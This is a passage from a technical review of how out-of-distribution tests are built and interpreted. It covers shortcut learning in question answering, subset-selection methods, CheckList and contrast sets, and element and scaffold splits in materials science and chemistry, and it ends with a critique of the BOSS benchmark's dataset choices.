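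Training on TriviaQA therefore produces a model with large drops, but testing on it ranks other models' shortcut reliance fairly well. Both can happen because a dataset can contain a shortcut often enough for a model to learn it, yet still contain enough exceptions to lower the score of a model that relies on it heavily. How well a dataset works for training is therefore a poor guide to how well it works for testing.

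Mikula and colleagues retrained BERT-base with methods meant to reduce its reliance on one shortcut feature at a time, then measured the drop in performance on SQuAD and F1 on three OOD datasets. One method, confidence regularization, makes the model less confident on training examples that the shortcut solves. Another, LearnedMixin, trains the model alongside a second model that has already learned the shortcut, so that learning it does less to lower the main model's training loss.

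| Feature and method | Drop before | Drop after | Change in F1: AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to question words, confidence regularization | 8.6 | 9.7 | +1.4 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| Answer length, LearnedMixin | 12.5 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −19.7 | −3.3 |

Confidence regularization raised the average OOD score by 2.8 points, but the model's dependence on the shortcut also grew slightly. A paper that reported only OOD scores could have presented this as successful shortcut removal. LearnedMixin nearly eliminated the answer-length drop, but F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by almost 20 points. People show a 13.6-point drop themselves, so removing nearly all of it may have damaged the model's ability to recognize a sensible answer. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that robustness and OOD accuracy conflict.

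The evidence covers only question answering and a small number of known shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues used five of the seven shortcuts researchers had described for that task, choosing those that mattered for most of their models. A model might avoid all of them and depend on another that nobody has described. Štefánik and colleagues also found too few documented shortcuts in other tasks to repeat the study, listing only three for natural language inference.

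### Failures hidden by an average

Even when a shortcut does fail in the OOD data, it may fail on only some examples. Consider two invented models and a test set in which 77% of the examples punish a shortcut slightly and 23% reward better general ability:

| | Less accurate model (ID) | More accurate model (ID) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 77% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy on the 23% | 40% | 70% |
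| Accuracy on the whole OOD test | 70.8% | 76.2% |

The model with higher accuracy on the ID data also has higher overall accuracy on the OOD test, even though it is less accurate on more than three quarters of the OOD examples. Plotting overall OOD accuracy against ID accuracy would show the two rising together.

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets when nobody has labelled them in advance. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. It gives every example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimizes

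corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The correlation is across models, and the second term penalizes any departure from the chosen size. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% are for choosing the settings, and the final correlation is computed on the remaining 20%.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last two columns give the correlation for an equally large set of the most misclassified examples and the rank correlation for the OODSelect subset. Rank correlation is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

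| OOD test | Subset | Whole test | Subset | Most misclassified | Subset, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new source | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
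| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

For the X-rays, the paper's text gives slightly different correlations, 0.86 for the whole test and −0.60 for the subset.

These subsets are large, but a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article for general readers, reports that some of the best X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That change in ranking could reflect a large drop in accuracy or, as in the invented example, a drop of two points.

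### Hard examples, wrong labels or shortcuts?

OODSelect searches for examples where better models do worse, so finding some is not surprising. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore tried to show that the subsets reflect shortcuts rather than just difficult or badly labelled examples.

The most convincing check tested models that had played no part in choosing the examples, and the inverse trend appeared in them. For the X-rays it also appeared, with a different strength, when the two groups of models came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The better models therefore make some of the same mistakes. The check doesn't show why they make them, and because it reused the same examples, it doesn't show that the trend would appear in new X-rays.

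To rule out difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues compared each subset with the examples that models most often misclassified. They report that the correlation for those examples was near zero. For the smallest sets, it is usually exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every example wrong, and a test that everyone fails can't show a trend in either direction. Larger sets provide a better comparison:

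| 5,000 examples from | OODSelect | Most misclassified | OODSelect, by rank | Most misclassified, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | −0.98 | −0.40 | −0.95 | −0.29 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | −0.99 | −0.32 | −0.93 | −0.31 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | −0.43 | −0.44 | 0.40 | −0.63 |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain what OODSelect found for the X-rays and hospital 4. For hospital 5, the hardest images show the same inverse correlation as the OODSelect subset, and a much clearer one when measured by rank. The results for PACS are also weak, because the subset is small and its rank correlation is positive.

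Wrong labels can also produce an inverse trend without any shortcut. If a tissue image contains a tumour but is labelled "normal", a better model is more likely to answer "tumour" and be marked wrong. Comparing a subset with the hardest examples doesn't rule this out, so the labels need a separate check. Most of the 55,000 X-rays are probably labelled correctly, but a mislabelled minority could still produce an inverse trend on average if the other images showed little trend. Having radiologists relabel a random sample of the subset would help show whether wrong labels explain the trend.

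Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on these datasets, and the results are some evidence against the wrong-label explanation. Models with higher ID accuracy usually scored higher on the OODSelect subsets too, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the subsets were mostly mislabeled, better vision-language models should have scored lower. This evidence is stronger for everyday photographs than for X-rays or tissue images, on which general-purpose models may do little better than guess.

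Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating those correlations as proof that vision-language models avoid shortcuts. Such models may have trained on both the ID and OOD images, or on neither. In either case, a subset chosen using models trained on one source may not be a useful test for a model trained on different data.

It would also help to know what the selected examples have in common. On TerraIncognita, OODSelect tended to pick partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs and leave out centred bobcats in daylight, which is consistent with a model that depends on good visibility. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the whole test. The proportion of images showing medical devices also differed significantly. The share labelled "No Finding" was almost the same, 39% and 38%, so the subset isn't just one class. But a seven-point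 difference doesn't define a clear group of patients. Language and vision models gave inconsistent results when asked to describe the subsets.

The evidence supports the claim that a rising trend can hide groups on which better models do worse, most clearly for the X-rays and CivilComments, but it doesn't establish that shortcuts cause all of these trends. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an early version of their abstract that the overall trend is often an artefact of combining different kinds of example, but in the final version they say only that it "can be".

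### Testing one ability at a time

OODSelect needs hundreds of models. CheckList, a method from 2020, takes less computation because researchers write tests for abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. It has three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples that any competent model should get right.
- **Invariance:** small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typing error in a question.
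- **Directional expectation:** changes that should affect the answer in a known way, such as replacing one city's name with another's in only one of two matching questions.

Gupta and colleagues applied 53 such tests to their 19 models from 2019 to 2022 after fine-tuning them on QQP, where the task is to recognize duplicate questions. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary QQP test. Their overall CheckList scores were much lower and varied widely, and OPT-125M had the lowest at 51%. Each model scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of the individual tests. On seven tests, covering five abilities, every model scored below 60%.

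Larger models generally did better, but improvement levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by about ten points from one size to the next. Two models from 2023, LLaMA-2-13B and TüLU-2-13B, did no better than T5-11B.

A model's overall CheckList score depends on which tests someone chose to write, and the model may fail a test because the wording is unusual. The results are still useful because each failure concerns a named ability. A developer who sees a model fail on negation knows what to investigate, which an OOD score of 80% would not show.

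These results show that a model can have a high ID score and still rely on shortcuts, but models did not pass the usual OOD tests on QQP. Contrast sets for sentiment analysis are a closer comparison, because most of the 14 splits flagged by the 90% and three-point rule are sentiment splits.

### Changing an example just enough to change its answer

A contrast set pairs an ordinary test example with slightly edited versions that usually have different correct answers, much like the edited film reviews in c-IMDB. A model that judges a review by its general vocabulary will tend to give the same answer for the original and the edited review.

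The best fine-tuned sentiment classifier in the survey scored 95.7% on edited IMDB reviews, only 0.3 points below its ID accuracy. On this task, good OOD results were accompanied by good results on this finer test. On BoolQ, however, the best model scored 79.3% on the contrast set, 9.9 points below its ID accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-11B, a model from 2022, on contrast sets for a wider range of tasks. They gave it an instruction and eight examples for each task, although it had already trained on nearly all of these tasks. They measured consistency, the proportion of sets in which the model gets every version right. In every case, consistency was much lower than the model's score on the original examples. It was much higher than that of 2020 models on four datasets, but still low on all of these except IMDB.

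Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't improve consistency on any dataset. Taking the most common answer from several attempts helped on only two. Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average.

Low consistency isn't always a sign of shortcuts, because it is a stricter measure than accuracy. If a model gets each version right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all k versions right with probability

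p^k.

If a model with accuracy p makes mistakes at random, it gets every example in a set of k right with probability p^k. At 90% accuracy, that is 81% for sets of two and about 66% for sets of four, so even this model will appear less consistent than accurate. A fairer test compares accuracy on the original and edited examples, or compares consistency with p^k. The BoolQ result is the first kind of comparison, though its original examples come from the ordinary ID test.

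Some newer results show similar weaknesses. Boglioni et al. (2025) found that OPT-30B lost little accuracy from MNLI to SNLI but did poorly on HANS, though the small number of training examples may explain some of the errors. Nezhurina et al. (2026) published varied mathematics problems that work much like an invariance test, and even reasoning models from around the turn of 2025 were unstable on them. Later models may do better. The CheckList and contrast-set scores come from still older models, so a researcher using a current model would need to rerun the tests.

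## Do splits by element, structure or scaffold test new territory in materials science and chemistry?

Researchers in materials science and chemistry often build an OOD test by holding out a whole group, such as every material that contains one element, every crystal with one kind of symmetry, every molecule with one core structure, or every protein in one family. They do this because a random split puts very similar examples in both training and test data, so a model can do well just by copying the value of the nearest training example. Materials databases contain many versions of the same crystal with one element swapped or the lattice slightly distorted. Chemists make drug candidates in series, changing one side chain at a time, and related proteins share much of their sequence.

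Holding out an element, structure or scaffold removes that group from training but may leave similar materials or molecules. Whether the test covers new territory depends on how similar the remaining training data is to the held-out group.

Many of these tasks predict a number, so a gap appears as a rise in error and not as a fall in accuracy. The usual measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and R², which for predictions is

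R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true value in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

### Leaving out one element at a time

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of such splits in materials science. It covers over 700 OOD tests on three databases of computed properties: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). Each test held out one element, one row or column of the periodic table, or one class of crystal symmetry, and used the rest for training. The study excluded tests with fewer than 200 held-out materials.

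They compared five models. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees and use hand-designed descriptors. ALIGNN and GMP are neural networks: ALIGNN works on a graph of atoms and bonds, and GMP uses features of the electron density. LLM-Prop is a language model that reads a text description of the crystal.

Their main results concern formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. When they left one element out of the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks and XGBoost on 68%, although the training data contained nothing about how the missing element bonds. Splits by symmetry were easier still, with ALIGNN's R² above 0.95 for every held-out space group (the finest of the three symmetry classes) and above 0.98 for 88% of them.

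A model with an R² of 0.95 on missing elements can still have much larger errors than on a random split. On a random split of the Materials Project, ALIGNN's R² was 0.996, which leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5%, about 12 times as much. If the energies vary equally in both tests, the RMSE is about 3.5 times its value on the random split. These results show that the models remain useful for most missing elements, though they may be less accurate on them.

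The symmetry splits were easy because a slight stretch turns a cubic lattice into a tetragonal one, so removing every cubic crystal can leave near copies in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore also grouped crystals by how closely their structures matched a known prototype. ALIGNN and GMP still achieved an R² above 0.95 on every group except Heusler-like crystals, where ALIGNN scored 0.86.

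Tests on a left-out element are easy for a different reason. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a left-out element may fall between elements in the training data. Even with a small dataset of about 1,200 structures made only of the six metals from chromium to copper, XGBoost's R² was between 0.87 and 0.93 on a left-out metal, compared with 0.93 on the ID test.

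LLM-Prop did well on the ID test but was the worst model on most of the elements left out of training. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as a separate token and may never learn which elements are alike. If so, the same split is harder for a language model than for a model that is given information from the periodic table.

The main failures were on compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. It could therefore help rank such compounds even where its R² was poor, and a simple linear correction might remove much of the error.

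The abstract of the journal version (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2025) reports good performance on "many" tasks rather than the preprint's "most", and no longer gives the number of tasks. It still concludes that most such tests measure interpolation, meaning prediction within the region that the training data cover.

### Where the missing materials lie

That conclusion rests on a check of where each test material lies relative to the training data:

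1. Represent every material by the model's own internal features, called embeddings, or by the descriptors that the tree models use.
2. Project these features onto a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Estimate the density of training materials at each test material's position.
4. Count the test material as inside the training domain if that density is above 0.001.

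| Held-out materials | Database | Inside the training domain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% | Good overall |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | Lower error than on the ID test |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | Much lower R² for the 24% outside |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

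Researchers had already disputed Merchant and colleagues' claim that doing well on materials with five or more elements is an ability that emerges in large deep-learning models. Simple boosted trees also do well on this test, and ALIGNN's error on it fell steadily with more training data, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" implies.

The map is a rough guide. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between materials, and a density of 0.001 is meaningful only within a single map. For ALIGNN, the embeddings also come from a model that has never trained on the missing element, so the model may place an unfamiliar material near the training data. Li and colleagues found that errors were higher on average where training data were sparse, but density did not predict individual errors well.

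### More training data can make the hard tests worse

Whether test materials lie inside or outside the training domain also affects whether more training data helps. When Li and colleagues increased ALIGNN's training set from 100 to 100,000 materials without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds only grew. On OQMD, going from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen raised the error on hydrogen compounds fivefold, while the in-distribution error kept falling. The larger training set strengthened the model's tendency to overestimate.

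Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose, while its ID error kept falling. Choosing the training length by ID error would therefore give a worse model for fluorine compounds. More data improved results on materials with five or more elements but not on these other tests, so a researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that more data improves OOD results in general.

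An element that looks easy in a large database can also be a hard test in a narrower setting. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* describes a pretrained model of atomic interactions that its developers fine-tuned on molybdenum alloys, leaving out one added element at a time. The average energy error was 77 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom when fine-tuning excluded the element, and 20 when it included some examples. Excluding chromium, an outlier, from the averages changes them to 80 and 11.

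Partial exposure removed most of the error, so the main problem for most of these elements was missing data, not the difficulty of the alloys. Chromium's error was still 136 meV with partial exposure, so something else must make it hard to predict.

### When the OOD materials are no farther away

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 rules for dividing materials, six based on composition and nine on structure. Each rule divides a dataset in two, for example into oxides and everything else. The larger part supplies the training data and the ID test, and the smaller part becomes the OOD test. They trained four kinds of graph neural network on five properties and kept 264 combinations of network, property and rule.

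The OOD error was higher than the ID error in only 153 of them, or 58%. Some differences were large, and they went in both directions. ALIGNN's MAE for the refractive index rose from 0.486 to 1.556 when halides were the OOD test set, but fell from 0.504 to 0.164 when perovskites were the test set.

To measure the shift without using the networks, Yu and colleagues calculated Magpie features, which summarize a material's composition. They take 22 properties of the elements, such as electronegativity and atomic radius, and record six statistics for each, including the average, minimum and maximum. This gives 132 numbers per material. The distance between the two pools is

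d = ‖(m_OOD − m_ID) / σ_ID‖,

where m is the average of each feature in a pool and σ_ID is its standard deviation in the ID pool.

In several settings, the pool of highly symmetric crystals was closer to the ID average than a random sample of ID materials was. With 132 features, a random sample of n materials is typically about √(132/n) from the average by chance. That distance is 1.2 for 98 materials, the average size of the tests on phonon frequencies. An "OOD" pool closer to the average than a random sample of the same size has no detectable shift in average composition.

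This doesn't prove that the crystals are familiar. The rule selects crystals by their symmetry, but Magpie features contain no information about structure, so a structural measure might separate the pools. A distance between averages can also mislead in either direction. Suppose the training data form two tight, equally sized clusters, at −3 and +3 on some feature. A test pool at 0 has the same average as the training data but is far from every training example, while one at +3 lies inside a cluster even though its average differs.

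Some of the published numbers also need checking. The paper defines its "cubic" and "high space group" rules identically, as space groups 195 to 230, yet reports different results for them. For shear modulus, ALIGNN's error rises from 0.068 to 0.119 under the first rule and falls from 0.083 to 0.081 under the second. In the perovskite dataset, the nitride and oxide splits have the same ID and OOD errors to four decimal places for two of the networks, which is very unlikely if the splits contain different materials. Some splits may therefore not contain the materials their names suggest, so the 58% figure is provisional.

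The same doubt applies to the clearest example of a large error at a small distance. On the oxide split, ALIGNN's error for shear modulus rose from 0.071 to 0.150, although the Magpie distance was below 1. A distance this small is hard to believe, because the Magpie features include each material's highest electronegativity, which should differ sharply between materials with and without oxygen.

Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether software could recognize the OOD materials from a trained network's embeddings. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD material gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of 15 detectors averaged 0.531. It did better where the network's error rose more from ID to OOD materials, but even among the 153 combinations with a higher OOD error, the size of the rise explained only 45% of the variation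 in its AUROC. Mislabelled splits would account for part of this failure. Even so, a detector's failure to flag a material is not good evidence that the network's prediction for it is safe.

### Splitting molecules by scaffold

In chemistry, the most common rule splits molecules by their Bemis–Murcko scaffold, which is the rings and the links between them, without the side chains. All molecules with the same scaffold go into the same set, either training or test. *Overrepresentation Bias Leads to Performance Overestimation in Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Prediction Models*, from 2026, still reports that scaffold splitting is widely regarded as the "gold standard" for testing extrapolation.

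But replacing a single carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen creates a new scaffold, even though the molecule hardly changes. Chemists usually measure similarity with fingerprints, lists of the small fragments that a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of molecules A and B is

T(A, B) = (fragments in both) / (fragments in either).

Scaffold splitting does not limit how similar test molecules can be to training molecules, as *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) points out, so near copies can end up on opposite sides of the split.

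Scaffold groups are also very uneven in size. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that a dataset of 2,039 molecules has 1,102 scaffold groups, 843 of which contain a single molecule, so holding out one of those 843 groups holds out only one molecule. Performance on this dataset stayed near the ceiling across 200 different scaffold splits. *KinDEL* (2024) introduces a dataset for finding molecules that block certain enzymes and rejects scaffold splitting as too easy. The dataset's molecules have about 300,000 scaffolds, the most common of which is a plain benzene ring.

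In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of splitting data with a random split. They trained 14 models, from random forests to pretrained graph neural networks, on eight datasets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules. The tasks included predicting whether a molecule causes mutations and whether it blocks a particular enzyme. The models performed about as well on scaffold splits as on random splits.

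Fooladi and colleagues got their hardest splits by projecting molecular fingerprints with UMAP, clustering nearby molecules and holding out whole clusters. The choice of split also changed which models looked best. Across models, ID and OOD performance correlated at about 0.9 on scaffold splits but only about 0.4 on cluster splits. Choosing the model with the best ID score is therefore fairly safe if new molecules differ from the training data as held-out scaffolds do, but much less safe if they differ as held-out clusters do.

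The finding that scaffold splits are easy doesn't hold for every property. The first three rows below come from *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), and the last from *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026).

| Property | Measure | Random split | Scaffold split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | RMSE | 1.083 | 1.492 | 38% more error |
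| Energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv) | RMSE | 1.701 | 3.107 | 83% more error |
| Lipophilicity | RMSE | 0.881 | 0.914 | 4% more error |
| Activity against HIV | AUROC | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.022 lower |

The first of these studies suggests that lipophilicity depends mainly on small groups of atoms, which also occur on other scaffolds. If so, a new scaffold adds little that matters to the prediction. The large rises for ESOL and FreeSolv may partly depend on which scaffolds were in the test set. Repeating the split with different allocations, as in the blood–brain barrier study, would help to show how much.

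Noise can also make a scaffold split look harmless. *A systematic study of key elements underlying molecular property prediction* reports that most models did worse on scaffold splits of opioid-related data, while MolBERT, a pretrained model, showed negligible differences on four datasets. But the paper recorded every non-significant difference as zero. Another model, GROVER, had only zeros, probably because its results varied so much between runs.

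### Harder splits are not always more realistic

*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes research on 60 datasets of cancer cell lines in which models scored much higher on scaffold splits than on UMAP splits, which force the test molecules further from the training molecules. The scaffold splits therefore overestimated how well models would find active molecules. The survey also reports Walters's criticisms that UMAP's projection captures only part of the similarity between molecules, and that the clusters often differ greatly in size, which makes scores more variable.

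An alternative is to limit similarity directly. In the Lo-Hi method, as Fooladi and colleagues applied it, no test molecule may have a Tanimoto similarity above 0.4 to any molecule in the ID data. Chains of similar molecules usually connect about 95% of a dataset, so the method has to break them by removing some molecules altogether. It removes as few as it can, but this still changes the dataset slightly.

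Even a strict limit can misrepresent real use. The survey cites Sheridan's finding that splits with very dissimilar test molecules give overly pessimistic results, and that the most realistic estimates come from training on older molecules and testing on newer ones. Drug projects often keep developing the same series, so the next molecule may well resemble earlier ones. A time split suits such projects, while a cluster split is better for searching unfamiliar chemistry.

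*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of distance from the other effects of splitting. It describes each scaffold group by chemical descriptors and gives it the score

q = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d),

where r is the group's distance from the median scaffold and d is its average distance from the ten nearest scaffolds. Both ranks run from 0 to 1. The groups with the highest scores, containing about 20% of the molecules, become the test set. A control split allocates the same groups in the same proportions by ordinary scaffold splitting. Comparing the two shows whether choosing remote groups matters beyond keeping scaffolds apart.

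### Varying the similarity gradually

A single split tests a model at only one level of similarity between the training and test data. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPECTRA, which makes a series of splits at different levels. The researcher first chooses a property that should affect generalization, such as the similarity of two protein sequences. SPECTRA then finds every pair of examples that share this property and builds splits with less and less overlap, the proportion of test examples that share the property with the training data.

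The overlap in established benchmarks was high. It was 97% in a test that holds out protein families. It was 71% in a test that holds out superfamilies, which are broader groups of related proteins, and there the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower. A time-based split of data on how molecules bind to proteins had an overlap of 76%.

For each model, Ektefaie and colleagues plotted performance against a setting s that runs from 0 (most overlap) to 1 (least), and summarized the curve by the area under it:

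area = ∫₀¹ performance(s) ds.

All the models evaluated this way did worse as overlap fell, but by different amounts. In predicting resistance to the tuberculosis drug rifampicin, logistic regression fell from an AUROC above 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while ESM2, a language model pretrained on protein sequences, stayed above 0.7. In predicting how brightly variants of a protein glow, a fine-tuned version of ESM2 fell from a correlation above 0.9 to below 0.4.

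The curve is more informative than the area under it. Logistic regression had a high area of 0.86 for rifampicin, even though its performance fell to chance by the end of the curve. The test examples also change along the curve, so a drop in performance may be partly due to harder examples.

Pretraining complicates these results, as it does in language and vision. Across five tasks, ESM2's area had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the overlap between each task's data and ESM2's pretraining data. Five tasks is a small sample, but other protein models showed the same correlation on five more datasets.

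### Measuring distance and error together

Neither a distance nor an error is enough to show that a split tests extrapolation. The two together narrow down the possible explanations:

| | Error close to the ID error | Error well above the ID error |
|---|---|---|
| **Test items close to the training data** | The split tests interpolation | The items may be harder or have noisy labels, or the features may miss a relevant difference |
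| **Test items far from the training data** | The model may extrapolate well, or the distance may not matter for this property | The model may have failed to extrapolate, though the items may also be harder |

A researcher can make this check for one model and one split as follows:

1. Choose features that should matter for the property before looking at the errors. At least one set should not come from the model itself.
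2. Measure the distance from each OOD test item to its nearest training items, and do the same for the ID test items.
3. Find the distance that 95% of the ID items fall within, and count how many OOD items lie beyond it. If only about 5% do, the split has not moved the test any further from the training data by this measure.
4. Plot error against distance for both sets of items. If OOD items have larger errors than ID items at the same distance, something other than this distance is responsible.
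5. Repeat the check with different features.

The fifth step matters because the relevant distance can differ between models. Mutations that cause rifampicin resistance are concentrated in one short region of a gene. Ektefaie and colleagues compared splits with the same low sequence overlap and found that the AUROC of a convolutional network still varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The AUROC tended to be lower when the training and test mutations covered different parts of that region (a rank correlation of −0.51). ESM2, which processes a much longer stretch of sequence at once, showed no such decline.

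## How should a study choose or build its OOD tests?

Researchers can use distance and error to choose tests before a study begins, as well as to judge a split by element or scaffold. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used both to build BOSS, a suite of OOD tests for five language tasks. They had found that earlier studies mostly picked popular datasets, so some tests closely resembled the training data and others hardly lowered accuracy.

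### How BOSS chooses its datasets

For each task, BOSS has one training dataset and three OOD tests, chosen by three rules:

1. The training dataset should be large and varied, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task.
2. The tests should come from different text sources, with at most one dataset per source, and should not be too similar to the training data.
3. Among the candidates that remain, the ones that cause the largest drop for a baseline model take priority.

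To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. They averaged the vectors of all the texts in a dataset and compared the averages c of two datasets:

similarity(A, B) = 100 × (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖).

For sentiment analysis, they had seven candidate datasets. They chose Amazon Reviews for training because it has enough examples for each label and covers 29 kinds of product. They then trained T5-large on Amazon Reviews and tested the model on all seven datasets.

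| Dataset | Material | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94% | Training and ID test |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63% | None |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to defeat models | 57.30 | 47.38% | OOD test |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.22 | 89.25% | None |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69% | None |
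| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16% | OOD test |
| SemEval | Twitter posts | 24.74 | 49.90% | OOD test |

Similarity is a poor guide to difficulty here. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is, but T5-large did far worse on DynaSent than on Yelp. IMDB and SST both contain film reviews and are about equally similar to Amazon, yet accuracy on them differs by 17.5 points.

The labels may explain part of that difference. The model labels each text positive, negative or neutral, but the two datasets on which it scored highest, IMDB and DSC, have no neutral examples. Neutral texts are probably the hardest to recognize, which would make these two tests easier for a reason unrelated to their source. A fairer comparison would leave neutral examples out of every test or report accuracy for each label.

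On the other tasks, Yuan and colleagues sometimes chose datasets for their difficulty even when they were close to the training data. They excluded SNLI because its similarity to MNLI was 47.42, but kept WANLI at 85.23. They also kept AdversarialQA, with a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD, and AdvCivil, with a similarity of 95.17 to Civil Comments, a training dataset of online comments. They justify keeping these three datasets by saying that they or other researchers had built them from the training data to expose models' weaknesses. That is a good reason to use them as challenge sets, but a failure on AdversarialQA shows that a model struggles with hard questions about Wikipedia passages, not that it struggles with a new source.

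### What popularity leaves in and out

*GLUE-X* (2022) introduced an earlier suite. It has 8 training datasets and 16 test datasets, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). Yuan and colleagues say its datasets were chosen mainly for their popularity.

Gupta and colleagues criticise GLUE-X for leaving out the dialogue dataset DNLI while including SNLI and the mismatched MNLI test, which models trained on MNLI already handled well. GLUE-X's sentiment tests have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues list IMDB, Yelp and Amazon as the tests for models trained on SST, but when Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on SST-2, it lost less than one point on each.

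These tests are still useful because a smaller model may show a gap on them. But in a suite made up mostly of such tests, a strong model's high average would hide its weakness on dialogue.

BOSS avoids SNLI but also omits DNLI, because DNLI was not among its eight candidate datasets for natural language inference. A careful selection rule can't make up for an incomplete list of candidates, so a study should publish both the list and the rule.

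### Choosing a test because a model fails it

BOSS's third rule is circular if a study then uses the accuracy drop to show how fragile models are. T5-large averaged 75.0% across all six OOD candidates for sentiment, 15.9 points below its ID accuracy. Across the three that BOSS selected, it averaged 57.5%, or 33.5 points below. The model is the same, so more than half of the 33.5-point drop comes from the selection.

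The tests are also hard relative to the model Yuan and colleagues used to choose them. They gave the same tests to GPT-3.5, a larger model, with only an instruction and no fine-tuning. The differences from ID accuracy are in brackets.

| Dataset | T5, fine-tuned on the ID data | GPT-3.5, instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 90.94% | 85.63% |
| DynaSent | 47.38% (43.6) | 74.46% (11.2) |
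| SemEval | 49.90% (41.0) | 68.33% (17.3) |
| SST | 75.16% (15.8) | 77.04% (8.6) |
| MNLI (ID) | 89.40% | 68.78% |
| ANLI | 36.19% (53.2) | 46.84% (21.9) |
| ContractNLI | 37.06% (52.3) | 50.82% (18.0) |
| WANLI | 63.32% (26.1) | 48.95% (19.8) |

DynaSent was the hardest sentiment test for T5 but not for GPT-3.5, which scored 27 points higher on it than T5. (The paper attributes the T5 scores to T5-large in one place and T5-base in another.) On WANLI, GPT-3.5 scored 14 points lower than T5. So difficulty transferred only partly from T5 to GPT-3.5, and the order of difficulty could be different again for a current model. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still presents BOSS as a more challenging suite, which describes the results for T5 better than those for GPT-3.5 on sentiment.

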